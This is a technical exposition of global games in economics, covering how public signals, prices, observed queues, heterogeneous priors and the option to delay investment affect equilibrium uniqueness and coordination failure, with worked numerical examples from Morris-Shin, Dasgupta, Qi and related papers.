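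Public news has a large influence even when the equilibrium is unique. In the earlier case of σ = τ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, where the ratio is 2.0, a public signal of 0.50 gives a success threshold of 0.50. If the public signal is 0.55, each investor's estimate of the difficulty rises by only 0.025, but the threshold falls to 0.33. Each investor lowers her cutoff because she knows that the others have seen the same discouraging news and will lower theirs. Morris and Shin use this effect to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when a central banker merely repeats what everyone knows. Traders learn little about the economy from the announcement but a good deal about what other traders are thinking.

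*A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (Kuhle, 2013) gives investors different prior estimates of θ and lets everyone know how these estimates are distributed, much as banks publish conflicting exchange rate forecasts. Uniqueness then requires the squared inverse of the precision ratio plus the variance of the prior estimates to be at least 1/(2π). In the example with σ = 0.7, a standard deviation of about 0.18 among the prior estimates is enough to restore a unique equilibrium. Above 0.40, the equilibrium is unique however precise the priors and private signals are. Kuhle attributes this to disagreement leaving fewer moderates, whose choices could go either way depending on what they expect of each other.

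Investors may not know how precise their signals are. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) considers players who consider a range of possible precisions and judge the risky action by its worst expected payoff over that range. A game with three equilibria at a known precision can have only one when the range is wide enough. The cutoff in that equilibrium can still respond sharply to small changes in the public signal.

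Without a public signal, the threshold of 1 − c did not depend on σ, but this result relies on fixed payoffs. Iachan and Nenov (2014), in *Information Quality and Crises in Regime-Change Games*, let the gain from success and the loss from failure vary with θ. In a currency attack, a speculator earns more from success when the economy is weaker, but loses only a fixed trading cost if the attack fails. Less precise private signals give more weight to extreme values of θ, which raises the expected gain from attacking but not the expected loss, so more currencies fall. In a bank run, the bank's strength matters mainly to depositors who wait and whose bank survives. Less precise signals then make waiting more attractive and runs less frequent.

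### Prices and queues as sources of information

These comparisons all take the precision of public news as given. Andrew Atkeson, commenting on Morris and Shin's work, pointed out that financial markets produce public news, since a price combines what many traders privately know. If the price revealed θ completely, it would restore common knowledge and therefore both equilibria. Angeletos and Werning show that even a noisy price can restore both equilibria.

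In their model, speculators trade an asset before deciding whether to attack a currency. The asset pays θ, so it is worth more when the currency is harder to bring down. A trader buys if her private signal is above the price and sells if it is below, and she trades more heavily when her signal is more exact. Adding up all the traders gives a total demand of (θ − p)/(ρσ²), where p is the price and ρ is the traders' aversion to risk. The supply of the asset varies at random with standard deviation s, and nobody observes it. The price that balances demand and supply equals θ plus an error with standard deviation

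τ = ρsσ²

When traders know more, they trade more on what they know, and the price reveals more. Substituting this τ into the precision ratio gives 1/(ρ²s²σ³), which grows as private signals become more exact. With ρs = 1, the numbers are:

| Private standard deviation σ | Standard deviation of the price error | Precision ratio | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | One |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 2.9 | Several for some prices |
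| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.0 | Several for some prices |

When the public standard deviation stayed at 0.5, reducing σ from 0.7 to 0.5 left a single equilibrium. Here the same reduction nearly triples the ratio. Angeletos and Werning find that, as the noise vanishes, the currency survives at every θ between 0 and 1 in one equilibrium and falls at every such θ in another. These are the two equilibria of the common knowledge game.

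In a second version, the asset's payment depends on the size of the attack, as it did for a forward contract on the Argentine peso in 2001. A higher price discourages speculators from attacking, and a smaller attack makes the asset worth more. Demand can therefore rise with the price over some range, and three prices may equate demand with the same supply. The price can then take several values, although each speculator's best action is unique once she has seen it.

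The threat to uniqueness depends on how quickly the price becomes exact. Angeletos and Werning also examine an asset whose payment depends partly on something unrelated to the currency's strength. If this extra noise persists while σ shrinks, the price never becomes exact and uniqueness returns in the limit, but not if the payment depends on the attack itself. Whether a real market restores several equilibria therefore depends on what its prices reveal, which is an empirical question, though better private information probably does improve public information in most markets.

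The speculators might all see a noisy public count of how many are attacking, instead of a price. Several equilibria again exist if either the private noise or the noise in the count is small. The set-up is odd if taken literally, because each speculator reacts to actions that others are taking at the same moment. Angeletos and Werning treat it as shorthand for people being able to revise their choices, and they get similar results in a two-stage game where late movers see a public count of how many early movers attacked.

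*Observing Actions in Global Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2021) shows that the count doesn't have to be public. In its example, depositors gather outside a bank before it opens. Each sees roughly how long the queue is, with a different error, and can join or leave until the doors open. An equilibrium is a queue that nobody in it wants to leave and nobody outside it wants to join.

In the simplest version, each depositor gets one private signal of the margin A − θ, where A is the share of depositors in the queue and θ is the share needed to break the bank. Suppose the signal's error has a standard deviation of 0.2, θ is 0.5, and depositors join when their signal is positive. A queue of 99 percent can then persist, because almost every depositor gets a positive signal. A queue of less than 1 percent can also persist, because almost every depositor gets a negative one. With a standard deviation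 of 0.5, neither queue would last, because too many depositors would get a signal with the wrong sign. For this θ, several equilibria exist when the standard deviation is below 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

This reverses the usual rule that exact private signals lead to a unique equilibrium. As Grafenhofer and Kuhle point out, a private signal of θ carries some information about what others are doing, but this information doesn't improve as σ falls, because it concerns the investor's rank, which she never learns at the cutoff. A signal of A gives her direct information about what others are doing.

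In *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games*, Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2019) show that there are infinitely many equilibria if nobody misjudges turnout A by as much as one half. For any t between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which everyone acts when θ is below t and nobody acts otherwise. Anyone who sees a turnout above one half knows that everyone is acting and joins, while anyone who sees less knows that nobody is acting and stays out. Grafenhofer and Kuhle add that bank lobbies are traditionally large, which keeps queues off the street and makes it harder for depositors to see each other.

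These results apply when people can watch each other and change their minds before they commit, as when political parties hold test votes before the binding one or investors sign letters of intent. If the early actions were irreversible, latecomers could learn about θ by observing them, and precise private signals would once again favour a unique equilibrium. A model of a bank run therefore has to specify what depositors can see on the morning of the run as well as what they know about the bank.

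### Other small departures from common knowledge

Economists adopted global games partly because common knowledge is an unrealistic assumption and a little noise seems a realistic way to relax it. But there are many ways to relax common knowledge slightly, and they can lead to different outcomes. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) ask what happens when a modeller may choose any of them.

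Their theorem concerns rationalizable actions, which are those that survive when players repeatedly discard any action that is not a best reply to some belief about the others' remaining actions. In the linear form, if two investors know that θ is 0.6, each needs to be 60 percent sure that the other will invest before investing, so investing and staying out are both rationalizable.

Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate the problem with two versions of the electronic mail game, adapted here. In both, θ is 0.6 with probability one half, and only Anna learns θ. If θ is 0.6, the two computers exchange messages, each of which gets lost with probability one half.

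In the first version, θ is either 0.6 or 1.4, and the project is hopeless at 1.4. Coordination unravels as it did in the original game. If Ben has received nothing, he thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the project is hopeless, so he stays out. Anyone who sends a message and hears nothing back thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the message was lost. That leaves at most a 1/3 chance that the other player will invest, so neither player ever invests.

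In the second version, the alternative is an easy project with θ = −0.2, where investing pays even for someone who does it alone. If Ben has received nothing, he thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the project is easy and that Anna is investing, so he invests. If Anna has had no reply, she thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that Ben will invest, which is more than the 60 percent she needs. She therefore invests, and so does everyone further along the chain.

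After twenty messages, Anna and Ben know in both versions that θ is 0.6, that the other knows it, and so on for many layers. The first ten layers are the same in both versions, yet the only rationalizable action is to stay out in one and to invest in the other.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this holds generally. In any game with finitely many players, actions and possible beliefs, a small change in beliefs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. The new beliefs can be almost identical to the original ones through as many layers as we like, and the action remains the only rationalizable one after further small changes. The proof begins with players for whom some action is dominant. It then constructs players who expect to face them and so have only one best reply, players who expect to face those, and so on, until the unusual beliefs lie too many layers up for anyone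 to observe.

The theorem supports half of what van Damme and Carlsson claimed. Several actions are rationalizable only in what Weinstein and Yildiz call a "knife-edge" case, and almost any small change in beliefs removes all but one of them. (They use "almost" in a topological sense, which does not mean that such cases are improbable.) But the theorem undermines the selection of the risk-dominant action, because other small changes would have removed that action instead. Someone who knows only finitely many layers of beliefs can safely predict only what holds for every rationalizable action, so they cannot rule out any action in the investment game with θ = 0.6.

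A public signal can have the same effect without any messages. In another of their examples, based on Morris and Shin, the private and public noise both vanish while the precision ratio stays at exactly √(2π), so the equilibrium is always unique. The private signals eventually become far more exact than the public one, yet the cutoff still depends on the public signal y. At a difficulty of 0.6, two investors with almost exact private signals both invest if the public signal is 0.45 but stay out if it is 0.50.

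How much this matters depends on what makes two situations similar. In both message games, θ = 0.6 had a probability of only one half at the outset. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris require a nearby model to give the original game a prior probability close to 1. Under that requirement, some nearby model still selects staying out, which is risk-dominant at 0.6, but none selects investing. The public signal example has a similar weakness, because a gap of 0.15 between y and θ becomes extremely unlikely as the public signal becomes exact. Weinstein and Yildiz answer that many real situations have no outset. In their view, people arrive with beliefs about each other, and the modeller adds the prior later, as a device.

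The theorem also requires that every action be dominant at some possible value of θ. Penta (2013) argues that this condition is often an unnecessarily demanding test, because it drops every assumption about payoffs that the players might share. For instance, if Anna and Ben both know that no project ever pays for a lone investor, the second message game has no easy project to start from, so no chain of beliefs can make investing the only rationalizable action.

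Yildiz later worked out a more constructive answer with Morris and Shin. In *Common belief foundations of global games* (2016), they argue that the unique outcome in global games comes from a condition on rank beliefs, rather than from small noise as such. With two players, a uniform rank belief means that each player sees an even chance of being the more optimistic one, and this belief selects the risk-dominant action.

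In the message games, each message gets lost half the time, so whoever sent the last one thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other player is one step closer to the start of the chain. That is far enough from an even chance to spread either action. If messages get lost only 1 percent of the time, the 2/3 falls to 50.25 percent. In the version with the hopeless project, Anna then puts the chance that Ben will invest at 49.75 percent at most, still below the 60 percent she needs to invest, so staying out spreads as before. In the version with the easy project, she can count on only a 50.25 percent chance that he will invest, which is also too low, so the chain stops. When rank beliefs are nearly uniform, only the risk-dominant action can spread.

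The earlier theorem still holds for all the other beliefs people might have, but Morris, Shin and Yildiz provide a way to judge a particular application. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, had already questioned debates about the relative precision of signals when nobody can say what those signals are in real life, and had offered two conditions for uniqueness that do not mention precision. An economist who predicts the risk-dominant outcome has to argue that people near the point of indifference have little idea whether they are more or less optimistic than others. This is plausible for investors who have separately researched an obscure project, but much less so for depositors who can see a queue at the bank.

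### When investors choose what to learn

People also choose how much information to gather. In *Coordination with sequential information acquisition*, Liao and Szkup (2025) give each investor a free private signal and then let her buy a second one before she decides. Only investors with intermediate first signals buy it, because a second signal is unlikely to change the minds of those whose first was very favourable or very unfavourable.

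Under a flat prior, the success threshold stays at 1 − c regardless of the second signal's cost or precision. The same holds if investors can buy many signals one after another. Better information helps individual investors, since more of them join projects that will succeed and avoid ones that will fail. But exactly at the threshold, the share of investors who act is still 1 − c, so the same projects fail for lack of participants. With a proper prior, the result is only approximate, and the approximation is good when the prior is vague.

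Liao and Szkup then conclude that, to prevent coordination failure, only investors who would otherwise stay out should buy information. A second signal may persuade them to join, while it can only deter those who were about to join. When investors choose for themselves, too many optimists and too few pessimists buy. If a planner could direct the purchases, coordination failure would disappear as the number of available signals grew, but the planner would have to know each investor's private beliefs.

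The second signal in this model is private. When people can choose between sources, they also care who else uses them. Hellwig and Veldkamp, in *Knowing What Others Know*, find that people who want to do what others do also want to know what others know. A newspaper is more valuable to an investor if the other investors read it, because it then helps her predict their actions. Any public information she acquires beyond what the others have is in effect private, and worth less to her. They show that this drop in value allows several equilibria, in which everyone reads a lot or everyone reads little, whereas the choice of private information leads to only one.

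Uniqueness also depends on the kind of information investors can buy. Liao and Szkup's investors buy signals with normally distributed errors, which can never distinguish a difficulty θ of 0.399 from one of 0.401 with certainty. Suppose instead that an investor could pay a small fee to learn, without error, whether θ is below any one number she chooses. If all the others ask whether θ is below 0.4 and join when it is, the project succeeds exactly when θ is below 0.4, so she should ask the same question. This reasoning applies to every number between 0 and 1, so each is an equilibrium threshold, even though no investor sees a public signal or another investor's action.

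## An option to wait with a private view of who acted early

If a project stays open for a while, an investor can learn more without buying a second signal. She can wait and see how many others have joined, though the delay reduces her payoff. Dasgupta's working paper models this choice with an emerging-market project that investors can join at two dates. At the first, each investor sees her private signal and either joins for good or waits. At the second, those who waited get a private, slightly noisy reading of how many joined early, and may then join, also for good. The project succeeds if the total share who join over the two dates is at least θ.

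A successful project pays a return that grows with time, so a late investor earns less. On the usual scale, success gives an early investor 1 − c and a late investor 1 − k − c, where k is the cost of waiting. Failure costs either of them c, and never joining pays 0. k is positive and must be less than 1 − c, or a late investor would have nothing to gain. In this section's example, c = 0.3 and k = 0.35, so one unit of money returns 1 in the safe venture, 3.33 in a successful project joined early, and 2.17 in one joined late.

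### What early participation reveals

Suppose everyone joins early if her signal is below a cutoff x₁. The share who join early is then Φ((x₁ − θ)/σ), which falls as the difficulty θ rises, so anyone who knew this share exactly could work out θ. Dasgupta's late investors observe Φ⁻¹ of the share plus a normal error with standard deviation ω. The error differs from one investor to the next, as if each had heard from a different group of brokers. If 59 percent joined early and ω is 0.1, about 95 percent of the readings, converted back to shares, fall between 52 and 67 percent.

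Since Φ⁻¹ of the early share is (x₁ − θ)/σ, the reading amounts to a second private signal of θ, whose error has standard deviation σω. With σ = 0.05 and ω = 0.1, that standard deviation is 0.005, a tenth of the first signal's. The reading is so informative because a small change in difficulty moves many investors across the cutoff. Dasgupta chose Φ⁻¹ to keep the algebra simple, and any other increasing function of participation would give the same limit as the reading becomes exact.

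### The threshold when readings are nearly exact

Dasgupta first lets ω shrink towards zero and then σ. When ω is tiny, an investor who waits will almost certainly find out whether the project is going to succeed. Waiting therefore costs her k if it succeeds and saves her c if it fails. If she puts the chance of success at q, she is indifferent between joining now and waiting when qk = (1 − q)c, which gives

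q = c/(c + k)

In the one-stage model, the investor at the cutoff puts the chance of success at c, which is also the share of signals above the cutoff at the success threshold. By the same symmetry, a share c/(c + k) of investors here have signals above the early cutoff when the state is at the success threshold θ*, and they wait.

An investor who joins at the second date gains 1 − k − c if the project succeeds and loses c if it fails, so she joins if she thinks the chance of success is above c/(1 − k). By the same symmetry, a share c/(1 − k) of those who waited stay out when the difficulty is exactly θ*. This is true even if their readings are almost perfect, because at θ* an investor still cannot tell from her reading which side of the threshold the project is on.

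Multiplying the two shares gives the investors who never join. Everyone else joins at one date or the other, and at the threshold they are just enough:

θ* = 1 − [c/(c + k)] × [c/(1 − k)]

With one date, the threshold was 1 − c. The new one is higher whenever 0 < k < 1 − c, because

(c + k)(1 − k) = c + k(1 − c − k) > c,

so the share who never join, c²/[(c + k)(1 − k)], is less than c. Dasgupta (2007), in *Coordination and delay in global games*, states the result more generally: as the noise vanishes, an option to delay reduces coordination failure as long as the risky action pays more when taken early than when taken late.

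In the example, both fractions are 0.46, so 21 percent never join and the project succeeds up to a difficulty of 0.787 instead of 0.70. Under a flat prior this threshold applies at every σ, provided that the late readings are nearly exact. (Dasgupta gives θ a normal prior, so there the formula holds only as σ vanishes.) With σ = 0.05, the early cutoff is a signal of 0.792, and the two versions of the project compare as follows:

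| Difficulty | One date: share joining | Average payoff | Two dates: share joining early | Share joining late | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 94% | 0.66 | over 99% | under 1% | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 32% | −0.10 | 80% | 20% | 0.63 |
| 0.78 | 14% | −0.04 | 59% | 41% | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 7% | −0.02 | 43% | 0% | −0.13 |

Late investors join if more than about 54 percent joined early. At a difficulty of 0.78, 59 percent join early, which is too few for the project to succeed without followers but enough for the others to join, so it succeeds. At 0.80, only 43 percent join early, so nobody follows and the early investors lose their stakes. Just above the new threshold, a second date therefore makes investors worse off, because the prospect of followers makes them more willing to invest early. The range of difficulties where this happens narrows as σ shrinks.

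When σ is very small, hardly anyone uses the option to wait. If the difficulty is 0.75 and σ is 0.001, practically every investor gets a signal below the cutoff and joins at the first date. With only one date, the same project would have failed. Kováč and Steiner (2013) explain in *Reversibility in Dynamic Coordination Problems* that a rarely used option can have a large effect because the investor at the cutoff has a substantial chance of using it, however small the noise, and her indifference determines what everyone else does.

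### Free timing and assigned dates

Dasgupta tests whether spreading decisions over time, so that some investors can learn from others, is enough to produce the gain. In this version, an organiser assigns each investor to one of the two dates. Those assigned to the second date see a noisy reading of early participation, as before, but nobody chooses when to move or gets a second chance to invest.

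At the success threshold, a share 1 − c of the early group and a share 1 − c/(1 − k) of the late group join. The threshold is the average of these shares, weighted by group size. With half the investors in each group, it is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.538 = 0.619.

| Timing | Success threshold |
|---|---|
| Each investor chooses when to join | 0.787 |
| All must decide at the first date | 0.700 |
| Half assigned to each date | 0.619 |
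| All must decide at the second date | 0.538 |

Since the assigned threshold is an average of 0.70 and 0.538, no way of dividing the investors can match free timing. What the late group learns doesn't affect the threshold, because an investor at the cutoff still learns nothing about her rank from a more exact signal. It does help them avoid mistakes. With σ at 0.05 and ω at 0.5, if the project is 0.03 easier than the threshold, 92 percent of the late group join, compared with 76 percent if they had only their first signals. If it is 0.03 harder, 11 percent join instead of 31 percent.

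Free timing does better than the assigned order because investors sort themselves by optimism. Under the assigned order, investors in the early group who decline cannot join later, even if they would have done so after seeing others join. When investors choose their own dates, only the most optimistic join early. At the threshold, these are 54 percent of all investors, fewer than the 70 percent who would join if there were only one date. But more than half of those who held back join later, adding another 25 percent of all investors.

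### Why the cost of waiting should be neither low nor high

The cost of waiting has opposite effects at the two dates. A higher k persuades more investors to join early, but it also leaves less for a late investor to gain, so fewer of those who waited join afterwards. For c = 0.3, the shares at the success threshold are:

| Cost of waiting k | Share joining early | Share joining late | Success threshold |
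|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.775 |
| 0.35 | 0.538 | 0.249 | 0.787 |
| 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.150 | 0.775 |
| 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.750 |

To find the best k, note that the threshold is highest when the product (c + k)(1 − k) is largest. The two factors always add up to 1 + c, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So c + k = 1 − k, and

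k = (1 − c)/2

For c = 0.3 this is 0.35, the value used above. A successful late investor then gains half as much as an early one. The benefit disappears at either extreme. If waiting costs almost nothing, nearly all players near the threshold wait and play the one-stage game at the second date. If k is close to 1 − c, investing late is hardly worth the risk, so they play that game at the first date.

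Dasgupta explains the hump by the proportional change in the cost of waiting. When k is near zero, a small absolute increase in k multiplies that cost, while the value of what an investor learns by waiting stays the same, so many investors switch to joining early. When k is already large, the same absolute increase raises the cost by only a small proportion, so few investors switch, but it still drives away late investors.

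Dasgupta suggests applying the model to a government that wants to finance a long-term project with foreign money. The government could sell its bond in two instalments and tell investors how the first one went. The model would also indicate how much worse the second instalment's terms should be. But the model assumes that investors cannot trade the bond in the meantime, and that each has her own reading of early demand. An official announcement of that demand would be public information, which can bring back multiple equilibria.

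### Learning does the work

The gain could still come from the option itself, rather than from what investors learn by using it. Kováč and Steiner help to separate the two by extending the uniform rank belief to two-stage games, including ones where investors may delay. In Dasgupta's project, an early investor's return on success consists of k, the bonus for being early, and 1 − k, which every successful investor receives. The investor at the early cutoff can value k as if every early turnout from 0 to 1 were equally likely. She can value 1 − k as if every final turnout were equally likely and she had no chance to wait. These assumptions give the right answer when she compares joining now with waiting, although they are not her actual beliefs about both turnouts.

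Let e* be the share who join early when the difficulty is at the success threshold. The investor at the early cutoff is then indifferent when

k(1 − e*) + (1 − k)(1 − θ*) = c

With one date, the condition was 1 − θ* = c. Here the left-hand side is a weighted average of 1 − e* and 1 − θ*. If anyone joins late at the threshold, e* is less than θ*, so 1 − θ* is below the average, c, and θ* is above 1 − c. Under a flat prior, this is true however noisy the late readings are. If nobody joins late, e* equals θ* and the threshold is again 1 − c.

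The gain depends on ω, the error in the late readings. In the example, the threshold is 0.787 when the readings are nearly exact, about 0.75 when ω is 0.5, and about 0.725 when ω is 1, where a late reading is as informative as the first signal. As ω grows without limit, the threshold falls back toward 0.70.

Qi (2022), in *Learning and Strategic Delay in a Dynamic Coordination Game*, proves that if investors learn nothing by waiting, the option to wait leaves the equilibrium the same as in the one-stage game. An investor who learns nothing new will hold the same opinion at the second date as at the first. If she expects to gain by joining, she joins now because she would gain less later, and if she expects to lose, she doesn't join at either date. Nobody joins late, so early investors can't count on followers.

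Qi uses the linear payoff, which depends on final participation and is multiplied by a discount factor γ for investors who join late. Late investors again have private, noisy readings of early participation, which may have any precision. Qi contrasts the result with Dasgupta's, in which investors are almost fully informed and always benefit from the option to wait, and argues that learning is "almost immaterial" in that limit. The role of learning is hard to see in the limit, but the two models agree. In Dasgupta's model, the second reading is far more exact than the first signal even when both are nearly perfect, and without it the threshold also returns to 1 − c.

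In the one-stage linear game, the cutoff was a difficulty of 1/2, because the investor at the cutoff expected half of the others to join. Qi shows that late investors accept a difficulty above 1/2. An investor at the late cutoff expects half of the others to have more favourable revised estimates than her own, and all of these will have joined by the end. Some of the remaining half joined early, on a first signal that now looks too optimistic, and can't withdraw, so she expects more than half to take part.

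Qi also states that early investors are always stricter than in the one-stage game, because they give up the chance to learn. This holds when γ is high enough, but the proof has a gap. It starts from γ = 0, where by convention nobody joins late, and then raises γ. But some investors join late at any positive γ, however small. When γ is small, the investor at the early cutoff therefore expects more than half to take part and would get almost nothing from waiting, so she accepts a difficulty above 1/2. The option to wait can thus make early investors more cautious or bolder, depending on how much of the payoff remains after the delay.

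### Three effects on welfare

When the noise is negligible, investors are better off on average when the success threshold is higher, so the four timings rank in the same order by welfare as by threshold. Dasgupta distinguishes three effects that the option to wait has when there is more noise.

The coordination effect is the rise in the success threshold, which is greatest at an intermediate k. The learning effect is the gain from better decisions, since those who wait can join projects that will succeed and avoid the others. The direct payoff effect is that everyone who joins a successful project late loses k.

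Dasgupta calculates average welfare for c = 0.3, assuming that late signals are nearly exact and that the prior on the project's difficulty has a standard deviation of 1. When σ, the noise in first signals, is 0.001 or 0.1, investors rarely misjudge a project, so the coordination effect dominates and welfare is highest at an intermediate cost of waiting. When σ is 0.5 or 1, investors who act on their first signals often make mistakes, so the learning effect dominates. Welfare is then highest when waiting costs almost nothing, even though this gives up most of the improvement in the threshold. A policymaker who cares only whether the project succeeds would still choose an intermediate cost of waiting, so at high noise the borrower and the lenders would disagree about the best terms.

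Free timing gives higher welfare than a single early date at every cost and noise level that Dasgupta plots. It also gives higher welfare than assigning half the investors to each date. That assignment can beat the single early date only when signals are noisy and waiting costs little, so that the late group's better information is worth more than the projects lost.

The learning effect doesn't depend on k in this model, because a late investor's reading is equally precise whether few or many people joined early. No investor is large enough for her delay to deprive others of information, so there is no free-rider problem in which everyone waits for someone else to experiment. These assumptions are reasonable for a large market but not for a small group. At k = 0.01, only about 3 percent of investors join early at the threshold. In a group of 50, that is one or two people, and the others would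 learn very little from their decisions.

Even when investors can choose when to join, projects with θ between 0.787 and 1 fail. Dasgupta shows that a planner with no information of her own could improve on this by telling investors which cutoffs to use. Each investor would decide as if all the others were certain to join, and so would consider only whether θ is above 1. More people would then join at both dates, and with small noise almost every feasible project would succeed. The planner would have to enforce the cutoffs, because an investor whose signal is close to the prescribed cutoff would do better by staying out.

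### Uniqueness among threshold strategies

Dasgupta proves that the two-stage game has only one monotone equilibrium if the first signals are precise enough. With free timing and a prior standard deviation of 1, the condition is

σ < √(2π)/(1 + ω/√(1 + ω²))

When late readings are nearly exact, the limit is about 2.51, the same as in the one-stage game with this prior. It falls towards 1.25 as the readings become useless. An investor whose signal has noise with a standard deviation of 1.25 would know less from it than from the prior, so the condition is easy to meet.

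This result is weaker than in the one-stage game, where elimination from both ends removed every other strategy, including those without a threshold. Elimination breaks down here because what late investors can infer from early turnout depends on the strategy early investors used. If investors with low signals join early, high turnout suggests that the difficulty is low. If investors instead joined on certain ranges of signals and waited on others, the same turnout could indicate something else, and late investors would respond differently. Dasgupta leaves open whether an equilibrium of this second kind exists, and Qi leaves the same gap in the linear model.

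In Kováč and Steiner's model, late investors get a second signal about θ itself rather than about other people's actions, so the signal's meaning doesn't depend on anyone's strategy. Under their assumptions about payoffs, elimination then leaves a single strategy, which is monotone. They note that a suitable signal of early participation would lead to the same symmetric monotone equilibrium, but they could not exclude other equilibria in that case.

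So the threshold of 0.787 is a prediction about investors who use cutoffs and expect others to do so, which is natural when lower difficulty is always better news. Even if other equilibria exist, the monotone one shows that two dates allow an outcome that a single date does not. The payoff assumptions matter too, since Kováč and Steiner find that the option to delay causes more failures when late investors' profits depend on early investment but not the other way round.

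### More than two dates

Qi extends the linear model to any finite number of dates and again finds a single monotone equilibrium. If investors learn slowly and lose little by waiting, most of those who join do so at the first or last date. Optimists join at the first date, and a new wave joins at the last because investors who can no longer wait will accept a less attractive project. Only a few people join at each date in between, so an observer might wrongly conclude during that period that interest had run out.

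With enough rounds, coordination failure can almost disappear. *Efficient Dynamic Coordination with Individual Learning* (Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart, 2007) studies two investors who can each join a project once, in any of many rounds. Neither sees what the other does, but both receive a new private signal of the project's difficulty in every round. The project succeeds on its own if the difficulty is 0 or less and fails if it is 1 or more. In between, it succeeds if both investors have joined by the last round, even if they joined in different rounds.

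Suppose that success pays 0.4, failure costs 0.6, and both amounts shrink by 10 percent each round. In a single round with very precise signals, two investors would stay out of every project that needs them both. Each would have to be 60 percent sure that the other would join, which makes staying out risk-dominant. With many rounds, an investor joins at once if she puts the chance of success above 96 percent, because even perfect information in the next round would not make waiting worthwhile.

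The proof starts with easy projects and works up to hard ones. Suppose each investor joins as soon as she is 97 percent sure that the difficulty is below some level d. This is true for d = 0, where nobody needs a partner. If the difficulty is exactly d, her signals have a 3 percent chance of making her that confident in any given round. Over about 150 rounds with largely independent estimates, the chance that this happens at least once is 99 percent, and once is enough because she can't take her investment back. Each investor can therefore rely on the other to join eventually, both at d and at difficulties slightly above it. She can then safely join when she is 97 percent sure that the difficulty is below that slightly higher level. Repeating the argument raises the level until it reaches 1.

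In every round, the two players lack common p-belief that the project is feasible, for the high p they would need. Dasgupta and colleagues show that they need only a weaker condition, that each is confident at some point that the other will be confident at some point, and so on. Long games meet this condition even though some uncertainty about θ remains in every round.

This can take a very large number of rounds. Two of an investor's estimates are nearly independent only if the later one rests mostly on new signals, so if each round brings one equally precise signal, the total number of signals must grow many times over between one nearly independent estimate and the next. The result also depends on which action is irreversible. If the project needed both investors to recommit in every round, it would fail as soon as either became too pessimistic to do so, and this would happen at every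 difficulty above 0.

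## An option to wait when early participation is public

In Dasgupta's model, each late investor gets a slightly different reading of how many joined early. But in many projects everyone sees the same figure, as on a crowdfunding page that displays a running total. Park and colleagues (2026) model this public case, and their results depend heavily on what the agents who waited expect each other to do once they have all seen the figure.

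As in Qi's model, an agent who acts receives the final share of agents acting minus the difficulty θ, and an agent who acts late receives that amount multiplied by the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.8, a late agent loses a fifth of the gain. Nobody can withdraw after acting, and the noise σ in the first signals does not have to be small.

All agents share a standard normal prior for a project's difficulty, θ. Half of all projects have a difficulty below 0 and need no participants. About 34 percent lie between 0 and 1, where coordination matters, and the remaining 16 percent fail even if everyone acts. With linear payoffs, a project succeeds if the final share of agents who act is at least θ, in which case those who acted early do not lose.

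### What the early share reveals

Suppose everyone acts at the first stage if her signal is below a cutoff x₁. In a very large population, the early share e is then

e = Φ((x₁ − θ)/σ)

An agent who waited sees e and knows x₁ and σ, so she can solve for the difficulty:

θ = x₁ − σΦ⁻¹(e)

If x₁ is 0.9 and σ is 0.05, an early share of 16 percent means that the difficulty θ is 0.95. An agent who waited then learns nothing more from her own signal. All the agents who waited learn θ from the same early share, so θ becomes common knowledge among them.

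Park and colleagues justify this inference by letting the number of agents grow. In a finite group, chance affects the early share, so several difficulties could have produced it. But the likelihood of each wrong candidate shrinks exponentially with the size of the group. In the example, the expected early share at a difficulty of 0.94 is 21 percent. In a group of 100, a share of 16 percent is 40 percent as likely at a difficulty of 0.94 as at 0.95. In a group of 1,000, it is about 0.01 percent as likely.

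### Three regions at the second stage

Once the agents who waited know both θ and e, they decide by comparing the two. The middle column below uses the same cutoff and noise as before.

| Difficulty | Range if x₁ = 0.9 and σ = 0.05 | Best choice for agents who waited |
|---|---|---|
| θ below e | Below 0.85 | Act, whatever the others do |
| θ between e and 1 | 0.85 to 1 | Act if the others act, stay out if they stay out |
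| θ above 1 | Above 1 | Stay out, whatever the others do |

In the first region the project already has enough participants, and in the last even full participation is too little. Between them, an agent who waited gets γ(1 − θ) if all the others who waited also join, but γ(e − θ), which is negative, if she joins alone. So "all join" and "none joins" are both equilibria there, as they were when everyone knew the difficulty from the start. At a difficulty of 0.9, for example, half the agents act early, and each of them gains 0.1 if the other half follow and loses 0.4 if they don't.

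Qi also finds that several equilibria can arise when late investors see early participation publicly. A result in *Equilibria in a Dynamic Global Game*, by Heidhues and Melissas (2003), helps to show that the payoffs are not the cause. Agents in their model can also invest early, late or never, but those who wait each receive private good or bad news about the project. The outcome is unique if the payoffs have a property called dynamic strategic complementarity. This means that when more agents switch from staying out to investing late, or from investing late to investing early, neither switch becomes less attractive to anyone else. For example, if more agents invest late instead of staying out, investing early must not become less attractive compared with investing late.

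The property fails if late investors benefit more from each other than from early ones. In one of their examples, people buy a technology that becomes obsolete after a fixed number of years. Early buyers' equipment expires first, and late buyers then benefit only from each other, so a person may want to buy late just because others will. In Park and colleagues' model, early and late participants count equally towards the final share. Their payoffs have the property, and the second equilibrium comes from the public information.

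Park and colleagues assume that the agents who waited choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, so all of them join whenever θ is 1 or less.

### The first-stage cutoff

Given that assumption, if θ is 1 or less, everyone will have acted by the end. An agent whose signal is exactly x₁ then gets 1 − θ by acting now and γ(1 − θ) by waiting, so acting now is better by (1 − γ)(1 − θ). If θ is above 1, nobody will join late. She then loses θ − e by acting now and nothing by waiting, because she will see that the project is hopeless and stay out.

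Let G be her expectation of 1 − θ, counting it as 0 when θ is above 1. Let L be her expectation of θ − e, counting it as 0 when θ is 1 or less. She is indifferent when

(1 − γ)G = L

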